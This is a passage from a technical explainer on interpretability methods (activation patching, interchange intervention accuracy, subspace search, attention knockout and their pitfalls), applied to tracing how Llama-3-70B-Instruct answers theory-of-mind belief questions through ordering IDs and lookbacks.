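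Changing the order of the mentions controls for recency, but it also changes which earlier tokens each mention can attend to. In "Mark puts the cat in the box after taking it out of the basket", the last "basket" comes after "box" and can attend to it, which was impossible in the original. If a swap at that "basket" now has a larger effect, the information from "box" could be the reason.

Characters' names need the same controls. A researcher should treat a name's mention in the question separately from its mentions in the story, because the mention in the question can also relay information to the final position.

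The last control is to intervene on each mention separately and then on all of them together. For example, a researcher could write a second story with "drawer" in place of every "basket", and copy the vectors at those positions into the original run. With three mentions there are seven possible combinations, few enough to test them all. The results could follow one of these patterns:

| One mention at a time | All three together | Possible explanation |
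|---|---|---|
| One swap changes the answer to "drawer" | The answer changes | That mention supplies the information |
| No swap changes the answer | The answer changes | Several mentions supply the same information, or each supplies part of it |
| No swap changes the answer | The answer stays the same | The information is elsewhere, or the model has already copied it by that layer |

Testing positions jointly has made a large difference in the indirect-object task. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) removed a small subspace at the second mention of the repeated name, at the final position, or at both. It tested three sizes of GPT-2, Llama-3.1, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5, scoring them on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. In five of the six models, the score stayed between 0.76 and 0.88 when the subspace was removed only at the repeated name, and between 0.72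 and 0.97 when it was removed only at the final position. Removing it at both positions lowered the score to 0.55 or less. In the sixth, GPT-2 small, removing it at the repeated name alone was enough.

Attention heads can also work together in this way. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) searched GPT-2 small for the smallest set of heads sufficient for the same task, with a threshold score of 0.9. No single head scored above 0.073 and no pair above 0.466, but three S-inhibition heads together reached the threshold. The number of heads needed can vary between training runs. With a stricter threshold of 0.95, GPT-2 small needed four heads, while five models of the same size that differed only in their random seeds needed two or three.

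Swapping an early mention also changes the vectors at later mentions, because they attend to it. To measure what the early "basket" contributes by itself, a researcher can repeat the swap while keeping the later mentions' vectors at their original values. If the effect disappears, the early mention mattered because information from it had reached the later ones.

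## Testing a position by intervention

Logit-lens and attention readings provide hypotheses about what a model uses to produce its answer. For example, the logit lens might favour "coffee" at a middle layer of the final position, and a head there might attend to "coffee". The answer may still not depend on that vector or that head, because the preference might not affect later layers, and the head could pass on nothing useful or even suppress the word. A researcher can test each hypothesis by changing the relevant vector and checking whether the answer changes as predicted.

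### Swapping one vector

An interchange intervention replaces an activation in one run with the same activation from a run on a paired prompt. Many papers call it activation patching. Take the original restaurant story with the question about Carla and the cup, where the right answer is "coffee". In the counterfactual, Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea, then Bob fills the bottle with water, and the question is the same. The test has five steps:

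1. Write down the answer that the hypothesis predicts after the swap.
2. Run the model on the counterfactual and save the vector at the chosen position and layer.
3. Run the model on the original up to that layer, overwrite the vector at the matching position, and let the remaining layers run as usual.
4. Compare the new answer with the predicted one.
5. Repeat this for every pair and every layer.

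Two swaps with known results can be used to check the script. Copying a vector from the original run into itself should change nothing. Copying the vectors at every position of one layer should reproduce the counterfactual's output exactly, and *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves this for prompts of equal length. Copying only the final position's vector after the last layer should also reproduce that output, because the model computes its answer from that vector alone, so any model would get a perfect score there regardless of how it processed the story.

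### Interchange intervention accuracy

Researchers predict the result of a swap by writing the hypothesis as a short algorithm with named variables, such as "which drink to fetch". They run the algorithm on both stories, replace one variable in the original with its value from the counterfactual, and take the output as the prediction. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops the theory behind comparing an algorithm with a model in this way, partly to avoid "just-so" stories unconnected to the model's internal workings.

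Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of pairs for which the model and the algorithm agree:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\mathcal{L}_{h\leftarrow h(c_n)}(o_n) = \mathcal{H}_{A\leftarrow A(c_n)}(o_n)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the language model, $\mathcal{H}$ is the algorithm, and $o_n$ and $c_n$ are the original and counterfactual prompts of pair $n$. The swap replaces activation $h$ in the model and variable $A$ in the algorithm. The bracket equals 1 if the two outputs match and 0 otherwise.

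With 80 pairs, the number Prakash and colleagues use, 72 matches give an IIA of 0.90 with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.81 to 0.95, so a difference of a few points between neighbouring layers means little. The answer predicted after the swap should also differ from the model's normal answer. If the algorithm predicted no change for 20 of the 80 pairs, a swap with no effect would score 0.25.

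IIA can miss a large effect because it counts only changed answers. If the logit of "coffee" minus the logit of "beer" falls from 4 to 1, the model still answers "coffee". Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, therefore prefer to measure the fractional decrease in this difference, which here is $1 - 1/4 = 0.75$. One of their swaps reduced the logit difference by 46.7 per cent on average but changed only 4.2 per cent of the answers.

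### Swapping queries, keys or values

Swapping the residual stream at "coffee" can change both the key and the value at that position in later layers, so the result doesn't show which one mattered. A more precise test is to save a head's queries, keys and values separately and overwrite only one of the three.

On the lookback hypothesis, the binding lookback retrieves the drink's ordering ID, and the answer lookback then retrieves the drink itself. If a researcher swaps one part of attention in all the heads responsible for one lookback, the hypothesis predicts these answers:

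| What the researcher changes | Binding lookback | Answer lookback |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | "coffee" | "coffee" |
| Query at the final position, from the counterfactual | "beer" | "beer" |
| Keys at the two drinks, exchanged with each other | "beer" | "beer" |
| Values at the first and second drink, from the counterfactual | "coffee" | "water" |
| Query and values, from the counterfactual | "beer" | "tea" |
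| Query from the counterfactual, with the keys exchanged | "coffee" | "coffee" |

In the original story, the query matches the second drink. The counterfactual query matches the first, so the heads should attend to "beer". Exchanging the keys should also redirect them to "beer", and making both changes should return their attention to the second drink.

Swapping the values distinguishes the two lookbacks. In the answer lookback, the value contains the word, so the model should answer "water", the second drink in the counterfactual. In the binding lookback, the value contains only the ID for "second drink". That ID is the same in both stories, so the answer should stay "coffee".

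The query swap in the binding lookback can also reveal matching by name. The question is about Carla in both stories, so a head that matched on her name rather than her place in the order would still attend to "coffee".

In models with rotary encoding, the script should exchange the keys before the rotation, because each key moves to a new position.

The answers in the table are predictions, because Prakash and colleagues swapped residual-stream vectors and subspaces of those vectors. Steele and colleagues also intervened on the residual stream. They say a test of queries and keys is needed to show whether the subspace they found at the question acts as a lookback's pointer.

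### Freezing

A swap can affect later positions too, because they attend to the changed one. Freezing limits this spread by holding chosen activations at their values from the original run.

Sometimes a swap has an effect only with freezing. Prakash and colleagues copied the vectors at the characters and containers from a counterfactual with the opposite order, which changed Carla's character ID from second to first. They hypothesize that the drink in her sentence and the question both get the character ID from her name. If so, without freezing, both copies should change to "first" and still match, so the model should still answer "coffee". They found that few answers changed without freezing.

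They then repeated the swap with the vectors at both drinks frozen. "Coffee" kept its address for the second character while the question now pointed to the first, and the model answered "beer". Without this second test, a researcher could have wrongly concluded that the vectors at the names and containers don't carry ordering IDs.

A frozen run can show what each part does when separated from the others, but it combines vectors that no single story would produce, so the model never processes that combination in normal use.

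Researchers can also freeze the attention weights and let the vectors change. This shows whether a swap affects the answer by changing where later heads attend or by changing what they pass on.

### Attention knockout

Attention knockout stops chosen positions from attending to chosen earlier ones. The script sets the blocked attention scores to minus infinity before the softmax, so their weights become zero and the remaining weights still add up to 1. Suppose a head at the final position has attention weights of 0.6 on "coffee", 0.3 on "beer" and 0.1 on the first token. Blocking "coffee" raises the other two weights to 0.75 and 0.25.

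The test therefore both removes one contribution and increases the rest. Let the value at "coffee" raise the logit of "coffee" relative to "beer" by 2, let the value at "beer" lower it by 1, and let the first token have no effect. The head contributes 0.9 before the knockout and −0.75 after it. Removing "coffee" accounts for 1.2 of this drop of 1.65, and the extra weight on "beer" accounts for 0.45. In general, blocking position $j$ changes the head's average value by

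$$\frac{a_j}{1-a_j}\left(\bar{v} - v_j\right)$$

where $\bar{v}$ is the average before the knockout. If the blocked value is close to that average, the knockout has little effect even when the weight was large.

Setting a position's attention weight to zero after the softmax avoids redistributing that weight to other positions, but the remaining weights then add up to 0.4 instead of 1. Comparing this with masking the position before the softmax shows how much of the effect comes from redistribution.

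A knockout also tests only the direct link between two positions. If the full stop after "coffee" already holds information about the drink, the final position can still get it from there.

Prakash and colleagues used this technique, which they credit to Mor Geva and colleagues, to study what information reaches the second visibility sentence from earlier text. They blocked its attention to the second story sentence, the first visibility sentence or both, and then restored the link one layer at a time. Accuracy fell in all three cases. Some of the drop is expected, because the sentence names both characters and their ordering IDs must come from earlier text. But accuracy stayed low even at layers after those IDs had formed, especially with both links blocked. The researchers therefore speculate that information about the character in view, probably that character's ordering ID, also reaches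 the sentence.

### Searching for a subspace

Swapping a whole vector moves everything in it, including information unrelated to the hypothesis. A subspace swap replaces only the part that lies along certain directions. If the columns of $P$ are unit vectors at right angles to each other, the new vector is

$$h_{\text{new}} = PP^{\top}h_c + (I - PP^{\top})h_o$$

where $h_c$ comes from the counterfactual and $h_o$ from the original. The researcher still has to find the right directions.

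Prakash and colleagues saved the residual stream at one position for 500 prompts and used a singular value decomposition to find the directions, called singular vectors, that make up the saved activations. They then learned a mask value between 0 and 1 for each direction. They trained these values on 80 pairs to raise the logit of the predicted answer, with a penalty on their sum to keep the subspace small. After training, they rounded each value to 0 or 1 to fix the set of directions, and used another 80 pairs for validation.

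Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which directions to swap. The researcher chooses the number of directions, starts from random ones, and adjusts them by gradient descent so that the swap produces the predicted answer as reliably as possible. The language model's weights don't change. Steele and colleagues used DAS to find eight-dimensional subspaces for their belief stories.

DAS has more freedom than the mask. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the mask can select at most 500 directions from a space of 8,192 dimensions, while DAS can combine any of the 8,192 dimensions. DAS is therefore more likely to find a variable that doesn't align with the singular vectors, but it also has a higher risk of finding a swap that works for the wrong reason.

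### Swaps through unused directions

Makelov and colleagues explain how this can happen using a network with three hidden numbers. For an input $x$, the hidden vector is $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is twice the second number plus the third, so the output equals $x$. The first number varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero, so only the third carries the input's value to the output.

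Next, we swap the component along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which mixes the first two numbers, from a run with input 3 into a run with input 1. The hidden vector changes from (1, 0, 1) to (2, 1, 1), and the output changes from 1 to 3. Swapping the third number would have given the same output, but here the third number is still 1. The difference between the two runs in the first number has moved the second number from 0 to 1, a value it never has in a normal run.

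They found a similar case in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, in the feed-forward block of layer 8 at the final position. Earlier work had found that this block contributes very little. Here is how much each swap reduced the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one:

| What the researchers swapped | Decrease in logit difference |
|---|---|
| All the hidden activations in the feed-forward block | −8% |
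| One direction learned with DAS | 46.7% |
| The same direction without the part that can't affect the block's output | 13.5% |

The full swap slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right answer, while swapping along one learned direction removed nearly half of it. Most of that reduction disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the direction that the block's output matrix maps to zero. Feed-forward blocks are especially prone to this problem because the hidden vector has 3,072 dimensions and the output has 768, so at least 2,304 hidden dimensions have no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues argue that the residual stream is less prone to it, and they found a direction there that they consider faithful to the model's computation.

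Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet this definition of an illusion. They attribute the cases observed in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their subspaces.

The three-number network supports part of this reply. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the axes of its hidden layer makes the "illusory" direction the one that carries the signal. The labels are less arbitrary in GPT-2, where the output matrix determines which directions have no effect. The block may still contain two signals that normally cancel, but Makelov and colleagues find this implausible because their results suggest that many feed-forward blocks would have to contain such a pair.

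### When a part has more effect than the whole

A learned subspace can also exaggerate a real effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz show that if we split a vector's change into perpendicular parts, the effects of swapping each part approximately add up to the effect of swapping the whole vector. Swapping one part can therefore have a larger effect than swapping the whole vector only if the remaining parts have an opposite combined effect.

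In their two-dimensional example, the counterfactual changes the vector by (1, 0), and the output increases equally with both coordinates. Swapping the whole vector changes the output by 1. Swapping only along the direction halfway between (1, 0) and (1, 1) changes it by 1.207, and swapping only along the perpendicular direction changes it by −0.207. Training that rewards a larger effect will select the halfway direction, even though the information is in the first coordinate.

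In six small models, DAS had a significantly larger effect than swapping the whole vector at 16,489 of the 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region tested. At the last state before the output, the median DAS effect in each of fourteen models was between 1.64 and 3.00 times the effect of the whole vector. Changing the training objective to match the whole vector's effect, instead of rewarding a larger one, reduced the median difference to 3.0 per cent.

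The tasks were mostly about grammar, sentiment and facts, and none tested beliefs. But Prakash and colleagues also trained their mask to raise the logit of the predicted answer, so it could produce the same inflation. Their main results don't depend on the mask, because swapping whole residual-stream vectors changed the answers in the same way.

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the effect of swapping the whole vector next to the effect of swapping each learned subspace. They measure the whole-vector effect at the chosen position alone and together with one other region of the same layer, and keep the larger result. The joint swap is important for belief questions because in some layers of Llama-3-70B-Instruct, swapping the visibility sentence changes the answer only if the question and answer positions are swapped too. If swapping the whole vector has no effect in either case, an effect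 from swapping a subspace is not evidence that the model uses that position.

They also repeat each swap with later attention weights frozen. In the six small models, freezing them removed 58 per cent of the total excess from DAS but preserved 90 per cent of the whole-vector effect, so much of the excess came from changes in where later heads attended.

### Maps that can fit anything

DAS matches an algorithm's variables to directions in the model using a linear map, but causal abstraction does not require the map to be linear. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove, under assumptions they consider reasonable, that if maps can be of any complexity, one can match any neural network to any algorithm.

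If every story produces a slightly different vector, a sufficiently flexible map could work like a lookup table. It could label each vector "first drink" or "second drink" and replace it with whichever vector leads to the predicted answer. A perfect IIA would then reflect the table's contents. Restricting the map to linear functions prevents this, but it assumes that the model stores the information linearly. Without that assumption, Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose between a simple map and a more accurate one.

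Steele and colleagues respond by keeping their map linear and looking for results that it wasn't directly trained to produce. For example, a subspace trained on beliefs stated in the text also changed answers about beliefs the model had to infer. This is better evidence than a high IIA alone, because an arbitrary fit would have no obvious reason to transfer. The effect could still be inflated, since Tanyel and Ayvaz found inflation with a single linear direction.

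### Compensation by other heads

An ablation removes an activation, usually by replacing it with zeros or with its average over many prompts. Later attention heads may compensate for the loss, as they did when researchers removed the name-mover heads from GPT-2 small. Makelov and colleagues cite a 2023 study by McGrath and colleagues, which found that this compensation can also hide real effects when whole components are swapped.

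Suppose one head adds 3 to the logit of "coffee" and a later head adds 0.5. If we remove the first head, the later one adds 2.6 instead, so the logit falls by only 0.9. That is less than a third of what the first head contributed. Freezing the later head's output at 0.5 would show the full drop of 3.

The smaller drop measures how much the model depends on the first head when the other heads can compensate, and the larger drop measures what that head contributes in a normal run. Removing both heads together would also reveal the compensation, because the logit would fall by 3.5.

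### Controls

The usual control for a learned subspace is a random one with the same number of dimensions, at the same position and layer. Steele and colleagues report their effects relative to this baseline, but it is easy to beat. A random 16-dimensional subspace of Llama-3-70B's residual stream contains on average about 0.2 per cent of the squared difference between two vectors, so swapping it barely changes anything. A subspace trained to control a different variable is a stricter comparison.

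Researchers should also test the subspace on stories that they did not use to train it. Stories with new names and drinks can show whether the subspace merely fits the training examples. But Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the excess effect remained on held-out examples, because the learned direction can push every story the same way. The excess often disappeared in their experiments when the test sentences had a different construction or template, so holding out a whole CausalToM template is the better test, as it is for probes.

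The last control removes the subspace from an ordinary run, without a counterfactual. The script subtracts $PP^{\top}h$ from the vector $h$ and checks whether the model can still answer. Steele and colleagues used this test to argue that the model relies on their routing subspaces in normal use. The test does show that the answer in ordinary runs is sensitive to those directions, which a successful swap alone can't establish.

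The three-number network shows why this control isn't decisive. With an input of 1, removing the misleading direction changes the hidden vector from (1, 0, 1) to (0.5, −0.5, 1), and the output falls from 1 to 0. Removing the third number, which carries the signal, also gives 0. A researcher can tell the two directions apart by removing the first and second numbers separately, because neither removal changes the output. In a feed-forward block, a researcher can use the output matrix to split a learned direction in a similar way. The residual stream is harder to split because many later components read from it, and a direction that doesn't affect one may affect another.

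## Tracing one belief question through Llama-3-70B-Instruct

Prakash and colleagues used these interventions to follow a belief question through Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In the restaurant story without visibility sentences, the right answer to "What does Carla believe the cup contains?" is "coffee". According to them, the model numbers the characters, containers and drinks in order of appearance and uses the numbers to identify which drink the question is about. It retrieves the word "coffee" only about two thirds of the way through its 80 layers.

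| Position | Layers | What the position holds, according to the swaps |
|---|---|---|
| "Carla" and "cup" in the story | 20–34 | Ordering IDs for the second character and the second container |
| "coffee" | 33–38 | Copies of both IDs, next to the drink's own ID |
| "Carla" and "cup" in the question | Until about 34 | Copies of the same IDs on their way to the final position |
| Final position | 34–52 | A reference to the second drink |
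| Final position | After 56 | The word "coffee" |

These ranges show where a swap changes the answer, not exactly where the information exists. A swap has no effect before the information has formed, and it no longer has one after later positions have read the information, even if it is still there.

### A reference before the word

The most revealing experiment uses story pairs that differ in both character order and drinks. Carla comes second and pours coffee in the original, but comes first and pours tea in the counterfactual. For each of 80 pairs, the researchers copied the final-position vector from the counterfactual run into the original run, one layer at a time.

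Between layers 34 and 52, the answer consistently changed to "beer". After layer 56, the answer changed to "tea" in all 80 cases, so by then the vector contains the word.

"Beer" is the wrong answer to both prompts. It doesn't occur in the counterfactual, so the copied vector can't have contained it. The vector must have contained a reference to the first drink in whichever story the model is processing, which is tea in the counterfactual and beer in the original. Between layers 52 and 56, the model follows the reference and retrieves the word, a step Prakash and colleagues call the answer lookback.

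The result also rules out a search for Carla's name. If the copied vector had made the model look for what Carla poured, the answer would have stayed "coffee", because she pours coffee in the original.

The swap might still produce "beer" only because it damages the model's support for "coffee" and beer is the only other drink in the story. A story with three drinks is a better test, because damage alone wouldn't reliably favour the right one of the two remaining drinks. The researchers ran such a test on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and found the same mechanism.

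The content of the reference is less certain. Prakash and colleagues interpret it as the drink's ordering ID. But in every CausalToM story, the first character fills the first container with the first drink, so a vector encoding "first character and first container" would also lead to "beer". The swap therefore can't show whether the model has already looked up the drink's ID by that point or goes straight from the character and container to the word in a single lookback.

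### What the position of "coffee" holds

For the drinks, the researchers used the pairs with reordered sentences and swapped the vectors at matching words. After the swap, "beer" has the IDs of the second character and container, and "coffee" has those of the first. The question still refers to the second character and container, so the hypothesis predicts the answer "beer".

The model's answers matched this prediction best between layers 33 and 38. In earlier layers the swap didn't produce "beer", which makes sense if the vectors at the drink tokens don't yet contain the IDs.

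The drink token is therefore the best candidate in the story for a position that carries the character's belief. It is the earliest position that can combine Carla, the cup and coffee, and changing it changes the answer. But the information there is a record of who filled which container. In a story without visibility sentences, the model needs only that record to work out what Carla believes, and could use it just as well to answer a plain question about what the cup contains.

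The swap's effect is strongest only up to layer 38, which is earlier than the hypothesis predicts. The answer lookback takes place in layers 52 to 56, and the hypothesis is that it finds the drink by the ID stored at the drink's position. The swap moves that ID too, so it should keep working until about layer 52. A single lookback in layers 52 to 56 would also make the effect last that long. The early drop suggests that the model reads the drinks in two stages, and that the later stage depends on something the swap doesn't move, perhaps the drink's place in the text. Swapping only the values that the heads read from the drinks would test more directly whether there are two lookbacks.

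### Where the IDs come from

The IDs come from the names and containers in the story. Swapping the vectors at these words while freezing those at both drinks changed the answer to "beer" between layers 20 and 34.

The names and containers stop mattering at about the layer where the drinks start to matter, as expected if the model has copied the IDs by then.

Prakash and colleagues also tested questions where the right answer is "unknown", such as the one about Carla and the bottle. They swapped the character IDs at the names in the story and froze the container IDs and the drinks. The question then pointed to the first character and the first container, and the model's answer changed from "unknown" to a drink.

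This test is needed to rule out a shortcut in which the model ignores the character and looks up the container. A model using this shortcut would have answered "beer" to the question about Carla and the bottle from the start, and changing the character's ID would not have affected its answer.

The last two swaps replaced vectors in the question itself, one at the character's name and the other at the container. Either swap could change the answer from "unknown" to a drink. So the IDs pass through these two words and reach the final position by layer 34. The two IDs can only be combined at "cup" or later, because "Carla" comes first in the question.

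### When one character can see another

Adding "Bob can observe Carla's actions" makes "coffee" the right answer to the question about Bob and the cup. This sentence comes after the drinks are mentioned, so the vector at "coffee" still links the drink only to Carla. To answer correctly about Bob, the model has to change what it looks for.

Prakash and colleagues propose a mechanism called a visibility lookback. They hypothesize that, at the visibility sentence, the model creates a visibility ID that marks the relation between the observer and the observed character. One copy of the ID stays at that sentence as an address, and another goes to the question and answer tokens as a pointer. When the pointer matches the address, the question and answer tokens retrieve information about the observed character.

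They tested this with pairs in which the counterfactual changes "cannot observe" to "can observe":

| Vectors copied from the counterfactual | Layers where "unknown" changed to the drink |
|---|---|
| All tokens of the visibility sentence | 10–23 |
| Question and answer tokens | After 31 |
| Both | From 10 onwards |

The hypothesis explains why neither swap works alone between layers 24 and 31. By then the model has made both copies of the ID. Swapping the sentence changes only the address and swapping the later tokens changes only the pointer, so after either swap alone, the two no longer match.

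The joint swap's success is weaker evidence than it may seem. If the two stories are identical up to the visibility sentence, the joint swap replaces every vector that differs between the runs, so it has to produce the counterfactual's answer whatever the mechanism is. Most of the evidence therefore comes from the gap.

A gradual transfer of information could also produce a gap. Suppose the later tokens copy what they need from the visibility sentence steadily between layers 24 and 31, and the answer changes only when at least 70 per cent of the copied information comes from the counterfactual. Halfway through, either swap alone would change only half of that information, so neither would change the answer, even if the model used no pointer or address. Swapping only the keys at the visibility sentence, or only the queries at the question, could distinguish this from a lookback.

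The researchers think the retrieved information is the observed character's ordering ID. The model could then answer the question about Bob by searching for Carla's ID, which matches the one at "coffee". Their evidence is that in the attention knockout at the second visibility sentence, accuracy stayed low even after about layer 15, when the characters' IDs have already formed.

The knockout shows that the sentence needs something else from the earlier text but doesn't identify it. In a story with only two characters, Carla's ID, a marker for "the other character" and the ID of the coffee would all lead to the same answer. Stories with a third character could distinguish these possibilities, but none of the three models the researchers studied could consistently answer questions about such stories when they included visibility sentences, so the content of this lookback remains a conjecture.

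### How the model reaches "unknown"

The published pseudocode has no branch for "unknown", and the swaps that change the answer from "unknown" to a drink don't show where "unknown" comes from. The model could produce it by default or retrieve it from the instruction at the top of the prompt to answer "unknown" when the character has no belief.

A test modeled on the coffee and tea experiment could settle this. A researcher could replace "unknown" with "unsure" in the rules of the original prompt only, then copy the final position's vector into the original run from a counterfactual whose answer is "unknown". The model should answer "unknown" if the vector already holds the word, and "unsure" if it holds a reference to the rules.

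### Binding IDs

The idea that models connect words through abstract labels is older than the work on beliefs. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) studied texts in which Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand, and the model has to name the city where Bob lives. They proposed that the model gives "Alice" and "France" one label, which they called a binding ID, and gives "Bob" and "Thailand" another. The model then answers by finding the country whose binding ID matches that of the name in the question.

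If the label is a vector added to the word's own representation, it should be possible to change one without the other. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two labels by averaging over 500 samples, then used it to exchange the labels of the two countries in LLaMA-30B:

| Labels exchanged | Accuracy for the first name | Accuracy for the second name |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
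| Countries | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Names | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Countries and names | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Swapping one set of labels made the model attach each person to the wrong country, and swapping both sets restored the right answers. Adding random vectors of the same length made almost no difference. These results are convincing evidence that the model matches labels, because if the first swap had simply damaged the vectors, a second swap would not have restored the right answers.

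They also changed the position encodings used in attention so that the two names or the two countries swapped positions. The answers hardly changed. This makes it less likely that a drink's position in the text explains the early end of the drink swap in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, although their experiment used a different model and task.

Feng and Steinhardt found label information both at the name and at the token just after it, so they had to swap both. A researcher who swapped only "Carla" could underestimate what the name contributes.

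The labels also worked across tasks. With three people and three countries, guessing gives an accuracy of 0.33. When the researchers replaced the labels with ones estimated from the same task, accuracy was 0.88. Labels from a version that lists all the names before all the countries gave 0.87, and labels from a task about coloured shapes gave 0.71, but those from short biographies gave only 0.47. Feng and Steinhardt also describe a question-answering task where the model binds the words differently, so the mechanism isn't universal.

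### Ordering IDs

*Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* examined what such a label contains. Each prompt lists seven objects and their boxes, such as coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H, and then asks about one box. The researchers collected the vectors at the box's name in the question and used principal component analysis to find the main directions in which the vectors vary. In layer 8 of Llama-2-7B, the boxes lined up along one direction in the order the text introduced them.

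Moving the vector for "Z" one step along this direction changed the answer from "coffee" to "stone", and moving it two steps changed the answer to "map". Larger steps generally led to later objects, though the model sometimes repeated an object or skipped one.

The direction could have encoded the token's position in the text instead of the box's place in the list. To test this, the researchers put filler phrases of different lengths before the list, which moved every box later in the text without changing their order. The values along the direction had almost no correlation with the length of the filler.

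They also rewrote the text so that the objects and boxes were scattered around, with no object in any box. The ordering IDs of the objects and boxes still corresponded almost as closely as before. An ordering ID therefore doesn't encode that an object is in a box. The model needs a further step to link an object to its box, such as copying a container's ID to the drink that fills it.

This study looked only at vectors in the question and can't explain how the model encodes order in the context, a limitation the paper acknowledges. Prakash and colleagues examined that encoding by swapping vectors at the names, containers and drinks in the story. They note on their project page that a 2024 paper on entity tracking had already found a step similar to the answer lookback.

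### Retrieval by name and by direct pointer

Order is not the only thing a model can use to find a word. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, designed pairs of prompts that give different answers for three kinds of retrieval. In one original, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Tim. In the counterfactual, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Ann. They copied the vector at the final position from the counterfactual into the original, just before the model retrieves the answer:

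| What the copied vector refers to | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| The second pair in the list | "jam" |
| The pair that contains Ann | "ale" |
| The word "pie" itself | "pie" |

All three kinds of retrieval occur. With 20 pairs in the list, Gemma-2-2B relied almost entirely on order for the first and last pairs. In the middle of the list, order accounted for only about 20 per cent of its answers, and many of the rest came from nearby pairs. The model compensated for this imprecision by also using the name and the direct pointer.

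A direct pointer is hard to distinguish from the answer word because both lead to "pie". Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore used a counterfactual answer that did not occur in the original prompt. At the same layer, the model didn't produce this word, as expected if the vector held a pointer with nothing to point to. One layer later, the model did produce it.

A simple formula combining the three mechanisms produced probabilities that closely matched Gemma-2-2B's own, scoring about 0.95 on a scale where 1 means identical. Order alone scored 0.44, below the 0.50 from giving every candidate the same probability. Interventions on nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families showed a similar mixture of mechanisms.

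The restaurant story has only two groups of a character, a container and a drink, so each group is either first or last, where order works best. In the coffee and tea experiment, a search by name would have given "coffee", and a direct pointer to "tea" would have failed because the original doesn't mention tea. The model consistently answered "beer", which shows that order dominates in this story, but a story with ten characters might give a different result. The attention heads that matched boxes by both order and object name are another reason to expect a mixture of methods.

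The mechanism also depends on what the question asks for. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that models mainly use the direct pointer when the answer comes first in its group, as it would for "Who believes the cup contains coffee?", where the answer is a character's name. The causal mask prevents the model from storing anything about coffee at the earlier word "Carla", so it has to find the name another way.

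A single number per entity may also be too simple. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) reports a small subspace that encodes both which entity and which relation a piece of information belongs to, like the row and column of a table. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a linear method could read the entity and relation indices almost perfectly from a few components. CausalToM is poorly suited to distinguishing the two ideas, because each character has only one relation to one container.

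### Other models and other stories

Prakash and colleagues repeated the swaps on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, with 80 samples for each experiment, and concluded that both models use the same mechanism. The results show that the same positions matter in the same way. However, the researchers lacked the computing power to search for subspaces in these models, so they could not tell whether the IDs occupy only a small part of each vector, as they do in Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

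All three models could answer questions about stories with three characters, three containers and three drinks but no visibility sentences. The researchers ran the swaps for these longer stories only on the Qwen model, and again found both the binding lookback and the answer lookback.

They also tested Llama-3-70B-Instruct on BigToM, whose stories are more varied. In one pair, the answer to the original is "almond milk", the second of two kinds of milk in the story. The answer to the counterfactual is "thrilling plot", the first of two states in a completely different story. Copying the vector at the final position changed the answer from "almond milk" to "oat milk". The layers are close to those for CausalToM:

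| Effect | CausalToM | BigToM |
|---|---|---|
| The final position holds a reference | 34–52 | 33–51 |
| The final position holds the answer | After 56 | After 59 |
| Swapping the visibility sentence works alone | 10–23 | Up to 17 |
| Swapping the later tokens works alone | After 31 | After 26 |

In both datasets, the vector at the final position refers to a state by its order, and does so at about the same layers, but the subspaces that encode the reference differ considerably. A direction found on restaurant stories may therefore have no effect on a BigToM story. Feng and Steinhardt's labels, by contrast, often transferred between tasks.

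The researchers call the BigToM results preliminary because they couldn't build the pairs needed for every experiment. The model's task is also different in the milk story, where both states belong to the same pitcher, so the container's ID can't help the model choose between them.

### Stories in which something changes

In CausalToM, each character fills one container and nobody moves or replaces anything afterwards, so a character is either right about a container's contents or has no belief about them. The model never has to distinguish an object's old location from its new one, as it must to answer the question about Sally's marble. BigToM includes such changes, but the researchers could test only part of the mechanism there.

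The box experiments by Tang and colleagues suggest which parts of the account would still hold. When an instruction such as "Put the watch into Box 1" adds an object, CodeLlama-13B retrieves it in much the same way as an object from the opening list. Some of the attention heads that read the box number and pass on the object's place in the order are the same for both kinds of sentence. The earlier heads that connect an object to its box are mostly different, but patching heads from one circuit into the other showed that the two sets serve a similar function.

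The information about order also occupies the same part of the vector for objects from the opening list and objects added later. The researchers found a subspace at the final position for each kind of object, and swapping either subspace redirected the model to both kinds about equally well. Lookbacks therefore probably also work for facts that a story adds later.

Removing an object doesn't fit this pattern, because the model marks the object as gone and leaves its link to the old box in place. Tang and colleagues found that when an object moves, the model adds a remove tag to it and links it to the new box. They looked for the attention heads that later act on this tag but did not find them.

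In the story where Mark moves the cat while John is out, a lookback could find the basket or the box by its place in the order. The account doesn't yet explain how the model would choose the location John remembers over the cat's current location.

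## Separating a character's belief from the facts of the story

Unlike the restaurant story, a story with a false belief gives the same object two values, one that a character believes and one that is true in the story. Steele and colleagues studied this conflict with prompts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The model should answer "blue" when asked what color Anna thinks the cup is and "red" when asked what color it actually is.

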